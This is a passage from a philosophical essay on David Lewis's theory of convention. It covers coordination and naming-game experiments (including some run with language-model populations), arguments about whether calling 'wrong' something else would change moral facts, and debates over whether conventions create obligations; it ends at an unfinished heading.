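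Their history fits both the rule that the original caller rings back, which means Ben should ring, and the rule that the older person rings back, which means Ann should. If Ben follows the first rule and Ann the second, both will ring. If each follows the other's rule, both will wait. In both cases they fail to coordinate, even though they remember exactly the same events.

Stranger rules also fit the past. Drivers who have always kept right have also followed the rule "right until today, left from tomorrow". The American philosopher Nelson Goodman used artificial patterns like this to show that past observations do not by themselves settle what to expect. People who want to coordinate must also extend the past in the same way as each other. Sugden concludes that people can learn from precedent only if they have already solved another coordination problem, that of agreeing on what counts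 as similar.

This seems right, and it also applies to Skyrms's model. In the lantern example, we assumed that two lanterns on Monday and two lanterns on Tuesday were the same signal. But people need not have chosen their standards of similarity, since similar brains and upbringings may give them enough in common to get started. If so, a community has fewer real alternatives than a logician could invent, because nobody watching traffic would learn the rule about switching sides tomorrow.

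### Making up a code

Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues (2015), in *David Lewis in the Lab*, had students at the University of California, Irvine, play signalling games for money. Each of the 20 sessions had six senders and six receivers, and a computer paired them at random in every round. In the simplest game, the computer showed each sender one of two symbols, such as @ or !. The sender chose one of two signals, such as # or %, and the receiver tried to pick the symbol the sender had seen. Each pair then learned the result of their own round, but not how other pairs had done. The researchers chose symbols with no obvious connection and varied their order on the screen, so that no code would stand out.

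Each run lasted 60 rounds. The groups did best when there were only two symbols and neither was much more common than the other.

| Game | Runs | Runs that reached a signalling system |
|---|---|---|
| Two symbols, equally likely | 4 | 4 |
| Two symbols, one appearing 70 per cent of the time | 8 | 7 |
| Two symbols, one appearing 90 per cent of the time | 8 | 4 |
| Three symbols, equally likely | 10 | 3 |

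In the first game, most players were using a common code by the 30th round, although few groups reached a perfect one. One sender kept sending the same signal for both symbols, even though every receiver was ready to tell the signals apart. The groups with three symbols were still improving when the experiment ended, so more of them might have succeeded if it had run longer.

Bruner and colleagues checked individual runs and report in a footnote that different groups attached different signals to the same symbols. The groups came from the same pool of students and faced the same problem, so people could in practice arrive at either code.

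These students already spoke a language and knew what a signal was for, so the experiment can't show how people without language would create a code. But it suggests that a group can create one without much reasoning about one another's expectations. Cochran and Barrett (2020), in *How signaling conventions are established*, found that players tend to repeat what worked and change after a failure, with some reluctance to switch. This partly answers Young's doubt about applying evolutionary models to people.

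Precedent can also help people coordinate without determining which convention they settle on. In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, Mohan and Biro (2026) gave pairs of people a colour-matching game. The pairs developed arbitrary rankings of the colours and used them to choose between any two. When experienced players joined new partners, the new pairs formed conventions faster but did not reproduce the old rankings. Perhaps the experienced players had learned what kind of solution to look for.

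### Naming a face

In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) studied larger groups. They recruited people online, showed two players at a time a picture of a face, and asked each to type a name for it. Each player earned 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if they didn't. The players then changed partners and named the same face again. They didn't know how many people were playing, and they earned nothing for getting the whole group to agree.

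The researchers varied who could play with whom. In some groups, people played only with their four nearest neighbours along a line. In others, they played with four randomly assigned people, and in the rest, anyone could play with anyone. Only these fully mixed groups reached a common name. On average, 96 per cent of their members ended up using the most popular name, compared with 30 per cent in the line groups and 33 per cent in the random networks. Mixed groups of 24 agreed completely by about the 22nd round, and a mixed group of 96 also reached a common name.

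The players with fixed neighbours had more success at first, and pairs along a line sometimes matched half the time by the fourth round. But this left them with rival local names that neither side wanted to give up. People in the mixed groups kept changing names because they failed more often early on, until one name took over. Hawkins, Goodman and Goldstone, in *The Emergence of Social Norms and Conventions*, connect such results with regional differences in American vocabulary, such as calling the same fizzy drink "soda", "pop" or "coke".

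A fashionable name might have had an advantage from the start. To check, Centola and Baronchelli ran further trials with a fixed list of ten popular girls' names, in a different order for each player, and got similar results. In the trials where players could type anything, the players proposed more names than there were people in the group. Every group therefore had many names in use before it settled on one, though this doesn't show that all of them were equally likely to be chosen.

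### When a minority can change a convention

In 2018 Centola, Baronchelli and two colleagues used a similar game to study how a group abandons a convention. A committed minority kept using a new name, whatever their partners did. When the minority reached about 25 per cent of the group, it could get everyone else to adopt the name. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, puts the threshold between 21 and 25 per cent and notes that this figure comes from a single experiment.

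A simple calculation shows how a committed quarter of a group could get the other three quarters to adopt a new name. Suppose that the committed members always use the new name, while everyone else uses whichever name they heard in most of their last five meetings. If 25 per cent of the group are committed, an ordinary member at first has about a 10 per cent chance of having heard the new name at least three times out of five. When those people switch, about 33 per cent of the group are using the new name, so the rest hear it more often. Repeating the calculation raises the share to 40 per cent, then 49, 61, 78 and 94. If only 15 per cent are committed, the share levels off at about 20 per cent.

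The threshold in this example depends on how much people remember. If they went by hundreds of past meetings instead of five, a short run of luck would hardly affect them, and the committed group would have to be nearly half the population. Real thresholds seem to vary widely too. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), a study of large language models (LLMs), cites estimates from human societies ranging from 0.3 per cent for some linguistic and social changes to 40 per cent for gender conventions in corporate leadership. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites experiments by Andreoni and colleagues in which measurable features of a population predicted its tipping point.

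A convention can therefore survive when any one person departs from it and still be overturned by a fairly small group. In these experiments, the same people followed first one name and then another, which supports Lewis's claim that people could follow an alternative.

### Possible but not equally likely

Flint Ashery and colleagues also ran the naming game with groups of 24 copies of the same language model, which chose from ten letters and remembered their last five rounds. The groups settled on shared letters, but some letters won much more often than others, even when single copies had shown no preference on their first turn. The researchers call this collective bias. The share of a group needed to overturn a convention ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the convention. Barrie and Törnberg objected in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data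 leakage* (2025) that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce results they have read about. Flint Ashery and colleagues answered in a *Reply* (2025) that recognising the game would not tell a model which letter to choose. In 2026 Bin Tareaf tested twelve smaller models and found that groups agreed largely because their members already favoured the same name, even when each saw the names in a different order. None of the seven tipping points he could estimate fell within the human range.

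A shared leaning matters more in a larger group. Suppose each person has a 60 per cent chance of starting with option A and otherwise starts with B, and whatever the majority starts with becomes the convention. B wins about 32 per cent of the time in a group of 5, about 15 per cent in a group of 25, about 2 per cent in a group of 101, and practically never in a group of 1,001. Once established, B might last as well as A in all these groups, but the larger ones would hardly ever adopt it.

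In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when language models chose between two words. One word won more often in larger populations, and above a certain size every population that reached agreement chose it. That size ranged from two members to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. In some cases the losing word was also a stable equilibrium, so a population that had started with it would have kept it.

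Anagnou and Salge (*In Search of Machine Normativity*, 2026) would not count the losing word as a real alternative, because they think a regularity is a norm only if different communities in similar conditions can arrive at different ones. Lewis's condition is easier to meet, since it requires only that people would keep to the alternative if they had it. Anagnou and Salge's test seems too strict to replace Lewis's condition. A large population might never reach B by itself, but a small group could have adopted B by luck and then grown large. Like O'Connor's measure of arbitrariness, the test is more useful as a supplement.

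Farming contracts in India pass both tests. Anagnou and Salge cite a survey of more than 300 villages where landowners and labourers divided the harvest. Almost everyone in a village used the same shares, but the shares differed between villages with similar soil, rainfall and landholdings. The risk of a bad harvest helps explain why the villagers divided the crop instead of fixing a rent or a wage, but not why different villages settled on different shares.

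## What would change if our words had meant something else

Some Indian villages settled on different shares of the harvest, so labourers in some took home a larger part of the crop than labourers in others. If the villages had differed only in their names for the shares, every labourer would have taken home the same part. It is easy to tell a different practice from a different word here because grain is easy to measure, but it is harder when the word is "wrong" or "rude".

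### Whether English could have been different

Lewis treats a language as a function that pairs sentences with meanings, and a function could not have made different pairings. The function that doubles numbers could not have turned 3 into 7, because any function that does so is a different function. If "English" is the name of a function, English could not have paired "The dog is barking" with worlds in which a cat is purring. In *There's glory for you!*, a philosophical dialogue between Lewis Carroll's Alice and Humpty Dumpty, Alice realizes that she could have spoken a language in which "cat" means dogs, but that it would not have been her actual language.

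Yet it sounds true that English could have been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we can pick out a language either by its linguistic properties or by the people who speak it. If "English" stands for whatever language English people speak, then it could have been different because they could have used another function, just as the winner of a race could have been somebody else.

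Alice also concludes that how she uses a word cannot explain what it means, since its meaning in any given language is a mathematical fact. Humpty Dumpty replies that her usage can help explain which language she speaks. Lewis's conventions likewise help explain which language a whole population speaks.

Swapped English is an imaginary language just like English except that "wrong" means permitted and "permitted" means wrong. People could have had a convention of truthfulness and trust in Swapped English, and it would have sustained itself as well as ours does. To suppose that "wrong" had meant permitted is to suppose that English speakers had used Swapped English.

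### Calling a tail a leg

An old riddle asks how many legs a dog would have if we called its tail a leg. The traditional answer is four, because calling a tail a leg doesn't make it one. Abraham Lincoln told a version about a boy and his calf, according to a reminiscence quoted in *Lincoln quote sourced* (2007). According to *If you call your dog's tail, a leg* (2019), a Wisconsin newspaper reported in September 1862 that he had used the riddle on a group of religious leaders who wanted him to sign an Emancipation Proclamation at once. He doubted that it would free any slaves.

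Other people are just as sure that the answer is five. *Lincoln's Dog-Tail question (in honor of Presidents Day)* (2011) reports that some people on each side can't understand the other side's point.

The case for answering "four" rests on the difference between using a word and mentioning it. Kocurek, Jerzak and Rudolph (2020) compare two sentences in *Against Conventional Wisdom*. "If 'water' referred to gasoline, 'water fuels fire' would be true" is plainly correct, because "water fuels fire" would then be a true statement about gasoline. "If 'water' referred to gasoline, water would fuel fire" seems false, because speaking differently would not change the laws of chemistry. The first sentence puts "water fuels fire" in quotation marks, so it is about words that people could have used in another way, while the second ends by using the word "water" to talk about water.

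The American philosopher Saul Kripke stated the general rule that even when we imagine a world where everyone speaks German, or uses English words oddly, "in describing that world, we use English with our meanings and our references". He needed the rule for an argument about names. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are old names for the evening star and the morning star, which both turned out to be the planet Venus. If people had given the name "Hesperus" to Mars, they could have said truly, "Hesperus is not Phosphorus", even though Venus would still have been Venus.

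The same rule applies to moral words. On Lewis's account, whether people speak truly depends both on which language they use and on what the world is like. Switching to Swapped English would change the worlds in which the sentence "Torture is wrong" is true, but it would not make torture any less painful or give anyone a better reason to inflict it. If torture is wrong, it would still be wrong after the switch, so speakers of Swapped English who said "Torture is wrong" would speak falsely. They would correctly condemn torture by saying "Torture is permitted".

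### From arbitrary words to arbitrary facts

It is tempting to argue that because the word "wrong" is arbitrary, what it describes must be arbitrary too. Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. English speakers could have used Swapped English.
2. If they had, the sentence "Torture is wrong" would have been false.
3. The sentence "Torture is wrong" is true if and only if torture is wrong.
4. So if English speakers had used Swapped English, torture would not have been wrong.
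5. So it is arbitrary whether torture is wrong.

Steps 1 and 2 are correct. Step 3 is correct about the language we actually use, but step 4 follows only if step 3 would also have held among people who used Swapped English, and it would not have. In their language, "Torture is wrong" is true if and only if torture is permitted. The argument removes the quotation marks from their sentence as if it belonged to our language. Warren points out in *Logical Conventionalism* that when a sentence is true in another language, we have to translate it before we can assert it in our own. The correct translation of their "Torture is wrong" is "Torture is permitted".

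The argument would also support false conclusions. People could have used "leg" to cover tails, or "+" for an operation that gives 5 when applied to 68 and 57. If step 4 followed from the first three steps, using the words that way would have given dogs a fifth leg and changed the sum of 68 and 57.

Step 5 has another problem. In Lewis's sense, a convention is arbitrary if people could have kept to an alternative in the same way. Swapped English is an alternative to English, not to a way of treating prisoners. Someone who thinks a community could have made torture right by approving of it needs a separate argument about approval.

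### Counting Pluto as a planet

Kocurek and colleagues think that Kripke's rule has exceptions. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union redefined "planet" so that a planet has to be much more massive than anything else near its orbit, and Pluto no longer qualified. They imagine Beta, who accepts the new definition, arguing with someone who doesn't. Beta says that if Pluto were a planet, the solar system would have dozens of planets. Beta means that a definition broad enough to include Pluto would also include Ceres, Eris and many others, not that a change in Pluto's orbit would alter the orbits of other objects. To understand this, we have to interpret "planet" by a definition that Beta rejects. People also say that Pluto "used to be a planet", even though they know its orbit hasn't changed.

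On this view the riddle has two acceptable answers. A dog has four legs if we keep our own sense of "leg", and five if we adopt the sense imagined in the riddle. This view explains the disagreement better than supposing that everyone who answers "five" is confused.

The argument about torture fails even on the more generous reading. If we read step 4, "torture would not have been wrong", by the rules of Swapped English, it is true, but "wrong" means permitted in that language, so the step means only that torture would not have been permitted. Kocurek and colleagues also note, following Kripke, that when we let meanings shift like this, almost nothing is necessary, and even 2 + 2 and 4 could have been distinct. Since arithmetic is arbitrary in the same way, this arbitrariness gives us no special reason to doubt morality.

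The philosopher Iris Einheuser had earlier drawn a similar distinction to defend the view that our concepts partly determine what objects there are. Critics object that, on this view, Africa would have had no mountains if our conventions had been suitably different, which they consider absurd. In *Counterconventional Conditionals*, Einheuser (2006) replies that we can imagine an Africa without mountains in two ways. The land could have been flat, or people could have described the same high ground without dividing it into mountains. The view she defends implies only that different conventions could have produced the second case, in which the land has the same shape.

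Einheuser grants that people do not ordinarily understand such sentences this way. She compares them to a sentence about the weather, written in sunny Cambridge while it is raining in Chicago: "If I had written this in Chicago, then it would now be raining here." We hear this as false because "here" still means Cambridge, and writing from Chicago would not have changed the weather in Cambridge.

Some arguments about manners resemble the argument about whether Pluto is a planet. Two people may agree that guests who arrive ten minutes late annoy a few hosts and not others, and still disagree about whether to count this as rude. Kocurek and colleagues observe that "I count Pluto as a planet" sounds natural, while "I count Earth as a planet" sounds odd, because no sensible definition would exclude Earth. Similarly, "I count ten minutes late as rude" makes sense, but "I count spitting in the soup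 as rude" sounds odd because it implies that someone could reasonably disagree. People have some choice about where to draw the boundaries of a word like "rude", but that choice doesn't change whether a late guest annoys the host.

### Truth by convention

In the 1930s the logical positivists, including Rudolf Carnap and A. J. Ayer, argued that convention gives sentences their meanings and also makes the truths of logic and mathematics true. If we stipulate that "bachelor" means unmarried man, then "All bachelors are unmarried men" seems to be true whatever the world is like. They hoped to explain less trivial truths in the same way.

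Quine made two well-known objections. The earlier one, from 1936, is that there are infinitely many logical truths, but people can stipulate only finitely many things. They would have to derive the rest from their stipulations, which already requires logic. This resembles the difficulty of agreeing on a first language.

Quine's other objection concerns sentences such as "Everything is identical to itself". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everyone can agree that convention gives this sentence its meaning. But we could say that the sentence is true because everything is identical to itself, so why add that convention makes it true? *Linguistic convention and worldly fact* (Topey, 2019) sketches the general form of this argument, which has led most philosophers to regard truth by convention as absurd. Conventions can determine which proposition a sentence expresses, but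 whether that proposition is true depends on the world.

Jared Warren has developed the fullest recent defence of truth by convention in logic. He starts from the rules people follow when they reason, which they seldom state. English speakers, for example, are ready to infer "Ann swims" from "Ann swims and Ben swims". Warren holds that following such rules gives "and" its meaning, so the rules are automatically valid in the language of those who follow them. He concludes that anything they can prove by these rules alone is true in their language, and that convention fully explains why. These are not conventions in Lewis's sense, since Warren doesn't require them to solve a social coordination problem.

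This is a good answer to the objection about infinitely many truths, because nobody has to stipulate anything. Warren's reply to the argument that Topey sketches is more debatable. A sentence is true exactly when it expresses a fact, so critics infer that if conventions make the sentence true, they must also make the fact. Warren answers that what explains one of two equivalent things need not explain the other. But then convention may explain why the sentence "Everything is identical to itself" is true without explaining why everything is identical to itself. Warren sees nothing left to explain, because he denies that logic describes an independent reality, but anyone who thinks it does still faces Quine's question.

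Even if Warren is right, his defence does not support the inference from arbitrary words to arbitrary facts, which he himself rejects. The law of non-contradiction rules out, for example, that Ann both is and is not swimming. Suppose we had spoken a language in which the sentences we now use to state this law were false. Warren says that the law would not have been false, because we would merely have been using those sentences to express something else.

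His claim is also limited to sentences whose truth doesn't depend on empirical facts. He says that "Snow is white" is true partly because of our conventions and partly because of what snow is like. Nobody can prove "Torture is wrong" just from the rules for using "torture" and "wrong", as one can prove that Ann either is or is not swimming. "Murder is wrong" can perhaps be proved that way if "murder" means wrongful killing, but we can't learn from that definition which killings are wrongful, and changing it would not make any wrongful killing acceptable.

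Warren's view is most surprising when applied to "tonk", a connective invented by the logician Arthur Prior. One rule for "tonk" lets people infer "A tonk B" from A, and the other lets them infer B from "A tonk B". People who followed both rules could start with "Snow is white", infer "Snow is white tonk torture is permitted", and then infer "Torture is permitted". Most philosophers take the example to show that some rules cannot give a word a meaning. Warren accepts that if people really followed these rules, every sentence of their language would be true, but he adds that the language would be useless for conveying information about the world. If so, their sentence "Torture is permitted" would no longer mean that torture is permitted, and its truth would not make torture permissible.

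### Facts that do depend on practice

Some facts would have been different if people had behaved differently. Aristotle wrote that money exists by law and not by nature, and that "it is in our power to change it and make it useless". If everyone refused to accept a certain banknote, it would stop being money. Hume similarly traced property to a convention of leaving other people in possession of what they have. Such facts are still real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if a society's conventions make someone the owner of a house, it is simply true that they own it.

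The words for these things could still have been different without affecting the things themselves. If "money" had meant gravel, banknotes would have bought just as much bread.

Lincoln's riddle about calling a calf's tail a leg applies less well to slavery, because whether a person is legally free depends partly on what other people do. A proclamation can change who is free if courts and soldiers act on it. If everyone ignores it, it frees nobody, just as calling a tail a leg doesn't make it one.

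Sometimes saying the words is part of the practice. Hume thought that people bind themselves by saying "I promise" only because of a convention about those words. If "I promise" had been a way of wishing someone good morning, Ann would not have committed herself to anything by saying it to Ben. But suppose she has already promised to help him move house. If "promise" had meant sandwich in "Ann broke her promise", while people still bound themselves by saying "I promise", she would still have had to help him.

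### A rude gesture

Suppose people in Ann's town insult one another by flicking their chins. They could have used the gesture as a friendly greeting instead. They could also have used the word "rude" to mean friendly. The table shows whether the gesture gives offence in each case, and whether the sentence "Flicking your chin is rude" is true in the town's language.

| | People flick their chins as an insult | People flick their chins as a friendly greeting |
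|---|---|---|
| **"Rude" means rude** | *Change neither:* the gesture gives offence, and the sentence is true | *Change only the practice:* the gesture gives no offence, and the sentence is false |
| **"Rude" means friendly** | *Change only the word:* the gesture gives offence, and the sentence is false | *Change both:* the gesture gives no offence, and the sentence is true |

Whether flicking your chin gives offence depends on whether people use the gesture as an insult or a greeting, not on what the word "rude" means. If "rude" meant "friendly" but the gesture were still an insult, the sentence "Flicking your chin is rude" would be false, and Ben would be just as insulted when Ann flicked her chin at him. If people also used the gesture as a greeting, the sentence would be true, but it would mean that the gesture is friendly. A visitor who knew only that the townspeople spoke truly when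 they said the sentence would therefore not know whether to try the gesture.

A change in the word could still affect the practice indirectly. If "rude" gradually came to mean friendly, children might misunderstand their grandparents' warnings and start greeting people with the gesture. If enough of them did, it might stop giving offence. The direct cause would be the change in how people used the gesture and expected others to use it. If the children had understood the warnings, the word could have changed meaning without affecting the gesture.

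The chin flick is a signal, like the lanterns in the belfry, and the townspeople could have chosen another gesture for their insults even if they had no word for rudeness. An insult can also be a word. If Ann calls Ben a toad, he takes offence partly because of what "toad" conveys in their town, and he might have been flattered if people there had used it as praise. That would change how people insult each other, because calling someone a toad is itself the rude act. If only the word "rude" had meant something else, Ben would have been just as offended.

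## Whether people ought to follow conventions

Ben expects Ann not to call him a toad, and he also thinks she ought not to. Lewis's definition of a convention mentions only what people do, expect, prefer and know, not what they think anyone ought to do. But in a few pages of *Convention*, he argues that every convention is also a norm, by which he means a regularity that people believe they ought to conform to.

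### From preferences to "ought"

Applied to Ann on an American road, Lewis's argument goes like this:

1. Most other drivers will keep right.
2. Ann prefers to keep right if most others do.
3. Most others expect her to keep right, and have reason to expect it.
4. Most others prefer that she keep right if most of them do.
5. Ann has reason to believe all this.
6. So she has reason to believe that keeping right will serve her own preferences.
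7. She also has reason to believe that it will serve the preferences of most other drivers, who have reason to expect it of her.
8. Other things being equal, people ought to do what serves their own preferences.
9. Other things being equal, people ought to do what serves the preferences of others, especially when the others reasonably expect it.
10. So, other things being equal, Ann ought to keep right.

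Steps 1 to 5 come almost directly from the definition of a convention, and steps 6 and 7 follow from them. The word "ought" appears only in steps 8 and 9, which Lewis treats as what people generally presume. He argues that these two reasons for conforming apply to every convention, and he knows of no equally general reason for breaking conventions. He doesn't claim that the two reasons are strong. If a child runs into the road, for example, Ann may have a much better reason to swerve left.

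Lewis also explains why people disapprove of those who break a convention. If Ann keeps left, other drivers will be surprised. They can work out that she had reason to know what they expected and wanted, and that she has acted against her own interests as well as theirs. They will probably conclude that she is reckless or doesn't care about them, and they may reproach her, punish her or stop trusting her. Her wish to avoid this gives her another reason to keep right. Lewis concludes that any convention is "a socially enforced norm".

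In *Conventions and Moral Norms*, Verbeek (2008) thinks this is an exaggeration. People conventionally mark a bottle of poison with a skull and crossbones, but nobody is likely to complain if Ann writes POISON on it in bright, clear letters instead. Lewis could reply that her label still gives people the warning they wanted from the convention. But he would then be conceding that people object to the harm or inconvenience a breach causes, and not every breach causes any.

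### Three bakers

A convention can harm outsiders, as in Lewis's example of firms that quietly keep their prices in line. Suppose a town has three bakers, who together sell 1,000 loaves a week at $3 each. If they competed, a loaf would cost $2. They have never discussed prices, but each charges $3 because the others do, and each knows that anyone who charged less would start a price war and lose money. They could have settled on $2.90 in the same way. Their $3 price is therefore a convention, and it costs their customers an extra $1,000 a week.

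Steps 1 to 7 are true of the bakers. Each serves her own preferences and those of the other two by charging $3. The customers would prefer cheaper bread, but they aren't in the population that has the convention, so step 7 doesn't cover them. Step 9 is harder to restrict in this way. If people ought to do what serves the preferences of others, a baker has to consider not only her two competitors but also hundreds of customers who want her to cut the price.

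Lewis can answer that other things are not equal here, because the customers' wishes outweigh those of the other bakers. This answer is consistent with everything he wrote, but it makes his conclusion very modest. The fact that a practice is a convention shows at most that there is some reason to conform to it.

Step 8 has a different problem. A burglar who wants to get in quietly ought to oil the hinges, but only in the sense that oiling them is a good way to get what he wants. In the same sense, a baker who wants to keep her profits ought to keep to $3. If she has come to feel sorry for her customers and would rather charge less, step 8 gives her no reason to keep to that price. Lewis's definition allows for a few people like her, so some of the people most likely to ask whether they ought to conform have no self-interested reason to do so.

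If she cuts her price, the other bakers will be furious and the customers will be delighted. Lewis's explanation of disapproval correctly predicts the bakers' anger, but their anger doesn't show that she has done anything wrong.

Valković (2018), in *Normativity in Lewis’ and Bicchieri’s Accounts of Conventions and Norms*, discusses a society where everyone pays bribes. An official there expects and wants a bribe. Valković thinks this gives a visitor some reason to consider paying, though a conviction that bribery is wrong can easily outweigh it. But the official's wish may give the visitor no reason at all, since it is hard to see why a thief's wish for Ann's wallet should count in favour of handing it over.

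Verbeek distinguishes justifying a convention from justifying an individual's decision to comply with it. Lewis's theory is much better at justifying the individual's decision. The distinction hardly matters for which side of the road to drive on, because either side would do. In the bakers' case, each baker may have a good financial reason to charge $3 while the town would be better off if the arrangement collapsed.

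### Lunch at Imelda's Inn

*Norms and Conventions* (Southwood and Eriksson 2011) describes some friends who meet for lunch every Friday at noon at Imelda's Inn. They could have chosen another place or time, but each goes there then because the others do. The friends all loathe obligations, and they enjoy the lunches only because nobody has to come. If anyone began to feel that attendance was a duty, the pleasure would disappear and the lunches would stop. All of them know this about one another.

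The friends have a convention by Lewis's definition, but they don't accept any rule that requires them to turn up. Southwood and Eriksson conclude that no convention guarantees that people will accept such a rule. They think even the rule of the road could survive among people who believed nobody was ever required to do anything, as long as those people still wanted to avoid crashes.

The example refutes Lewis's claim that social enforcement is part of every convention. If Ben stays away one Friday, his friends will not think worse of him. The example is a weaker objection to step 10, because they would still like him to come, and wanting to please them is a reason to go. But a reason is not always a requirement. If Ann would enjoy Ben's company on a walk, he has some reason to join her but no duty to. Lewis uses "ought" for any such reason, while Southwood and Eriksson speak of a norm only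 when people accept that they must do something and are ready to criticize those who don't.

They argue that people can also have a norm without a convention. Suppose nearly everyone in Moldova disapproves of urinating in public swimming pools and knows that others disapprove, but most people secretly do it. They have a norm against it, although most of them break it. Or suppose all Australians secretly wish that everyone would go naked on the beach, yet each thinks that one mustn't. They have a norm that nobody wants to follow. A convention, by contrast, disappears if people generally stop conforming, or stop wanting to conform when others do.

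Southwood and Eriksson explain these differences by what conventions and norms are for. Conventions help people coordinate, while norms make people accountable to one another by giving them a recognized right to demand things, such as that colleagues wash their own coffee cups. Neither purpose guarantees a good result. Norms can support bigotry, and conventions can help people carry out "evil joint ventures", as the bakers do on a small scale.

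A convention can turn into a norm. Once everyone drives on the right, driving on the left endangers people, so it breaks the general rule against risking other people's lives, a rule that would exist without any convention. People also make plans that depend on a convention, and may suffer if someone breaks it. But some customs seem to become norms merely because people get used to them. Oxford dons pass the port to the left and think that one must, though passing it to the right would hurt nobody.

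### What a group owes itself

Margaret Gilbert has an explanation of why a don might feel bound to pass the port to the left. In her view, a convention is a principle that the members of a group have jointly accepted, which she calls a "group fiat". They needn't have said anything, as long as each has openly shown a willingness to go along. She compares two people travelling together with two strangers who share a seat on a train. If one of the companions falls behind in a crowd, the other ought to wait, because they have jointly committed themselves to staying together. The strangers have no such obligation. Nobody can cancel a joint commitment alone, which Gilbert thinks is why people feel they must apologize or make excuses when they break a convention.

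As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Gilbert can accept that Lewis's conventions tend to acquire the force of norms and still object that his account treats this force as inessential. She thinks it is part of what a convention is. She imagines a community where everyone takes tea at four and everyone knows it, but nobody regards the hour as compulsory. When Sally invites Charles for five, he is a little surprised but sees nothing improper in it. Gilbert says these people have no convention about when to have tea.

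Guala, in *The Normativity of Lewis Conventions*, finds it hard to say whether people ought to follow conventions, because people don't use the word precisely enough to settle it. That seems right. Gilbert herself later became more conciliatory, allowing in 2008 that Lewis's account might suit some social phenomena while hers suited others.

Marmor (1996), in *On convention*, raises the more serious objection that joint acceptance doesn't distinguish conventions from many other rules, and doesn't explain what reason anyone has to follow them. A family may jointly accept a rule against hitting, for example, but that rule is hardly a convention. And if a baker asks why she should keep charging $3, it doesn't help much to tell her that she and the others have accepted the price. At most, this explains why the others would feel let down if she changed it.

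Valković thinks that conventions have no special force to explain, because all their force comes from prudence, or concern for one's own interests, and from moral principles that would hold without any convention. Suppose that Ann is dividing a pie and Ben expects half. She may give him half because she wants him to like her or wants to avoid his anger, or for his sake, because he would otherwise be hungry or feel slighted. Valković can't see what other reason Ben's expectation could give her.

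Thank-you notes are a harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people who say "You really ought to send a thank-you note" don't seem to mean that not sending one would be immoral or bad for you. Suppose that Ann's host never opens his post and nobody else will know whether she wrote to him. Ann then has no reason to write if Valković is right, but she may still owe it to her social circle if Gilbert is. People's intuitions about such cases differ, but an experiment can at least show whether they keep to a convention after it stops being in their interest.

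### Nine rounds and a temptation

Guala and Luigi Mittone ran such an experiment with students at the universities of Exeter and Trento. The students played in anonymous groups of three and could not communicate. In each of ten rounds, everyone chose red or blue at a computer. If all three chose the same colour, each earned 10 tokens, worth 30 euro cents; otherwise they earned nothing. Most groups soon settled on a colour, usually red, perhaps because the red button was on the left.

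Before the tenth round, one player in each group learned from the computer that the payoffs had changed. If she kept to the group's colour, all three would get 200 tokens, or 6 euros. If she switched, she would get 300 tokens and the other two would get nothing. The others didn't know about the change, so she could be fairly sure they would choose the usual colour. They would find out what she had done only after the game was over.

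Some people would refuse to take money even from strangers they had never played with. To measure this, the researchers had other students make the same choice without the nine earlier rounds. Two players chose a colour, and the third saw their choices before deciding whether to match them.

| | Matched the others | Took the extra money |
|---|---|---|
| **After nine rounds together** | 71% | 29% |
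| **With no shared history** | 32% | 68% |

Self-interest favoured switching in both cases. Guala attributes the 32 per cent who matched the others without a shared history to general norms of fairness and kindness, and the other 39 percentage points to the history itself.

He also considers other explanations. The tempted player might have wanted to repay the others for choosing her colour, but people conformed just as often when a computer made the others' choices. Players might also have conformed in the tenth round merely out of habit. But in another experiment, with four tempting rounds instead of one, players did not become significantly more likely to switch by the fourth, although one might expect them to if they had only been slow to react.

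In *How history and convention create norms*, Guala and Mittone (2010) conclude that habits provide "extra glue" that keeps people together even when nobody is likely to punish them. Guala also concludes that Lewis's account of conventions is incomplete, because repeated coordination creates a pressure to conform that comes neither from self-interest nor from separate moral norms.

The numbers record what players did, and the sense of obligation is inferred from them. In a later experiment, *How norms emerge from conventions (and change)*, Przepiorka and colleagues (2022) looked for it more directly by asking players what they thought people should do, what they thought others believed people should do, and whether they approved of one another's behaviour. Conventions acquired the force of norms even in a short experiment, and this made them harder to change. The effect was especially strong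 when a convention treated people equally and the new incentive to abandon it was fairly small.

Lewis might not have to change his account much in response. According to step 9, other people's preferences count for more when they reasonably expect us to satisfy them. After nine rounds of red, the other two players have an excellent reason to expect red again, and the tempted player helped give them that reason. Valković could add that it is generally wrong to let people down after leading them to rely on you, whether or not a convention is involved. Guala's result shows clearly that more than self-interest keeps people following conventions, but it is weaker evidence that the additional force comes from the convention itself rather than from a moral principle about reliance.

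The players' behaviour also doesn't show whether they really had an obligation. The bakers might feel just as loyal to one another after nine years of selling expensive bread.

### Wanting to be the exception

The tempted player in Guala's experiment would profit by breaking a pattern that she wants the others to keep. Lewis knew that speakers face similar temptations. He wrote that everyone prefers general truthfulness to Babel, where nobody could rely on anyone's words. He inferred that each person has "an obligation of fair play" to be truthful in return for the benefits of other people's truthfulness. In the exceptional cases where someone would prefer to lie, this obligation is the only reason to tell the truth.

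Amadae (2011), in *Normativity and Instrumentalism in David Lewis' Convention*, argues that Lewis cannot derive an obligation to follow conventions from people's preferences. Ann may prefer a world where everyone is truthful to one where nobody is, but like best a world where everyone except her is truthful. Lewis tried to avoid the problem by defining preferences broadly enough to include a person's sense of obligation, but Amadae thinks this doesn't explain where the obligation comes from. The American philosopher John Rawls had also appealed to a duty of fair play. Rational choice theorists concluded that this duty did not follow from self-interest, and Rawls eventually agreed.

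This is a good objection to anyone who hopes to derive all obligations from self-interest. Amadae believes that Lewis hoped to do this, and reads him as mentioning other people's preferences only as extra support for what a person already has reason to do. But Lewis says that "one ought to do what answers to others' preferences", which is not a principle of self-interest. Guala and Valković both take it to be a moral principle that Lewis brings in from outside his theory. If they are right, Lewis assumed a moral principle without defending it, rather than trying to replace morality with preferences.

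### A prisoner's dilemma

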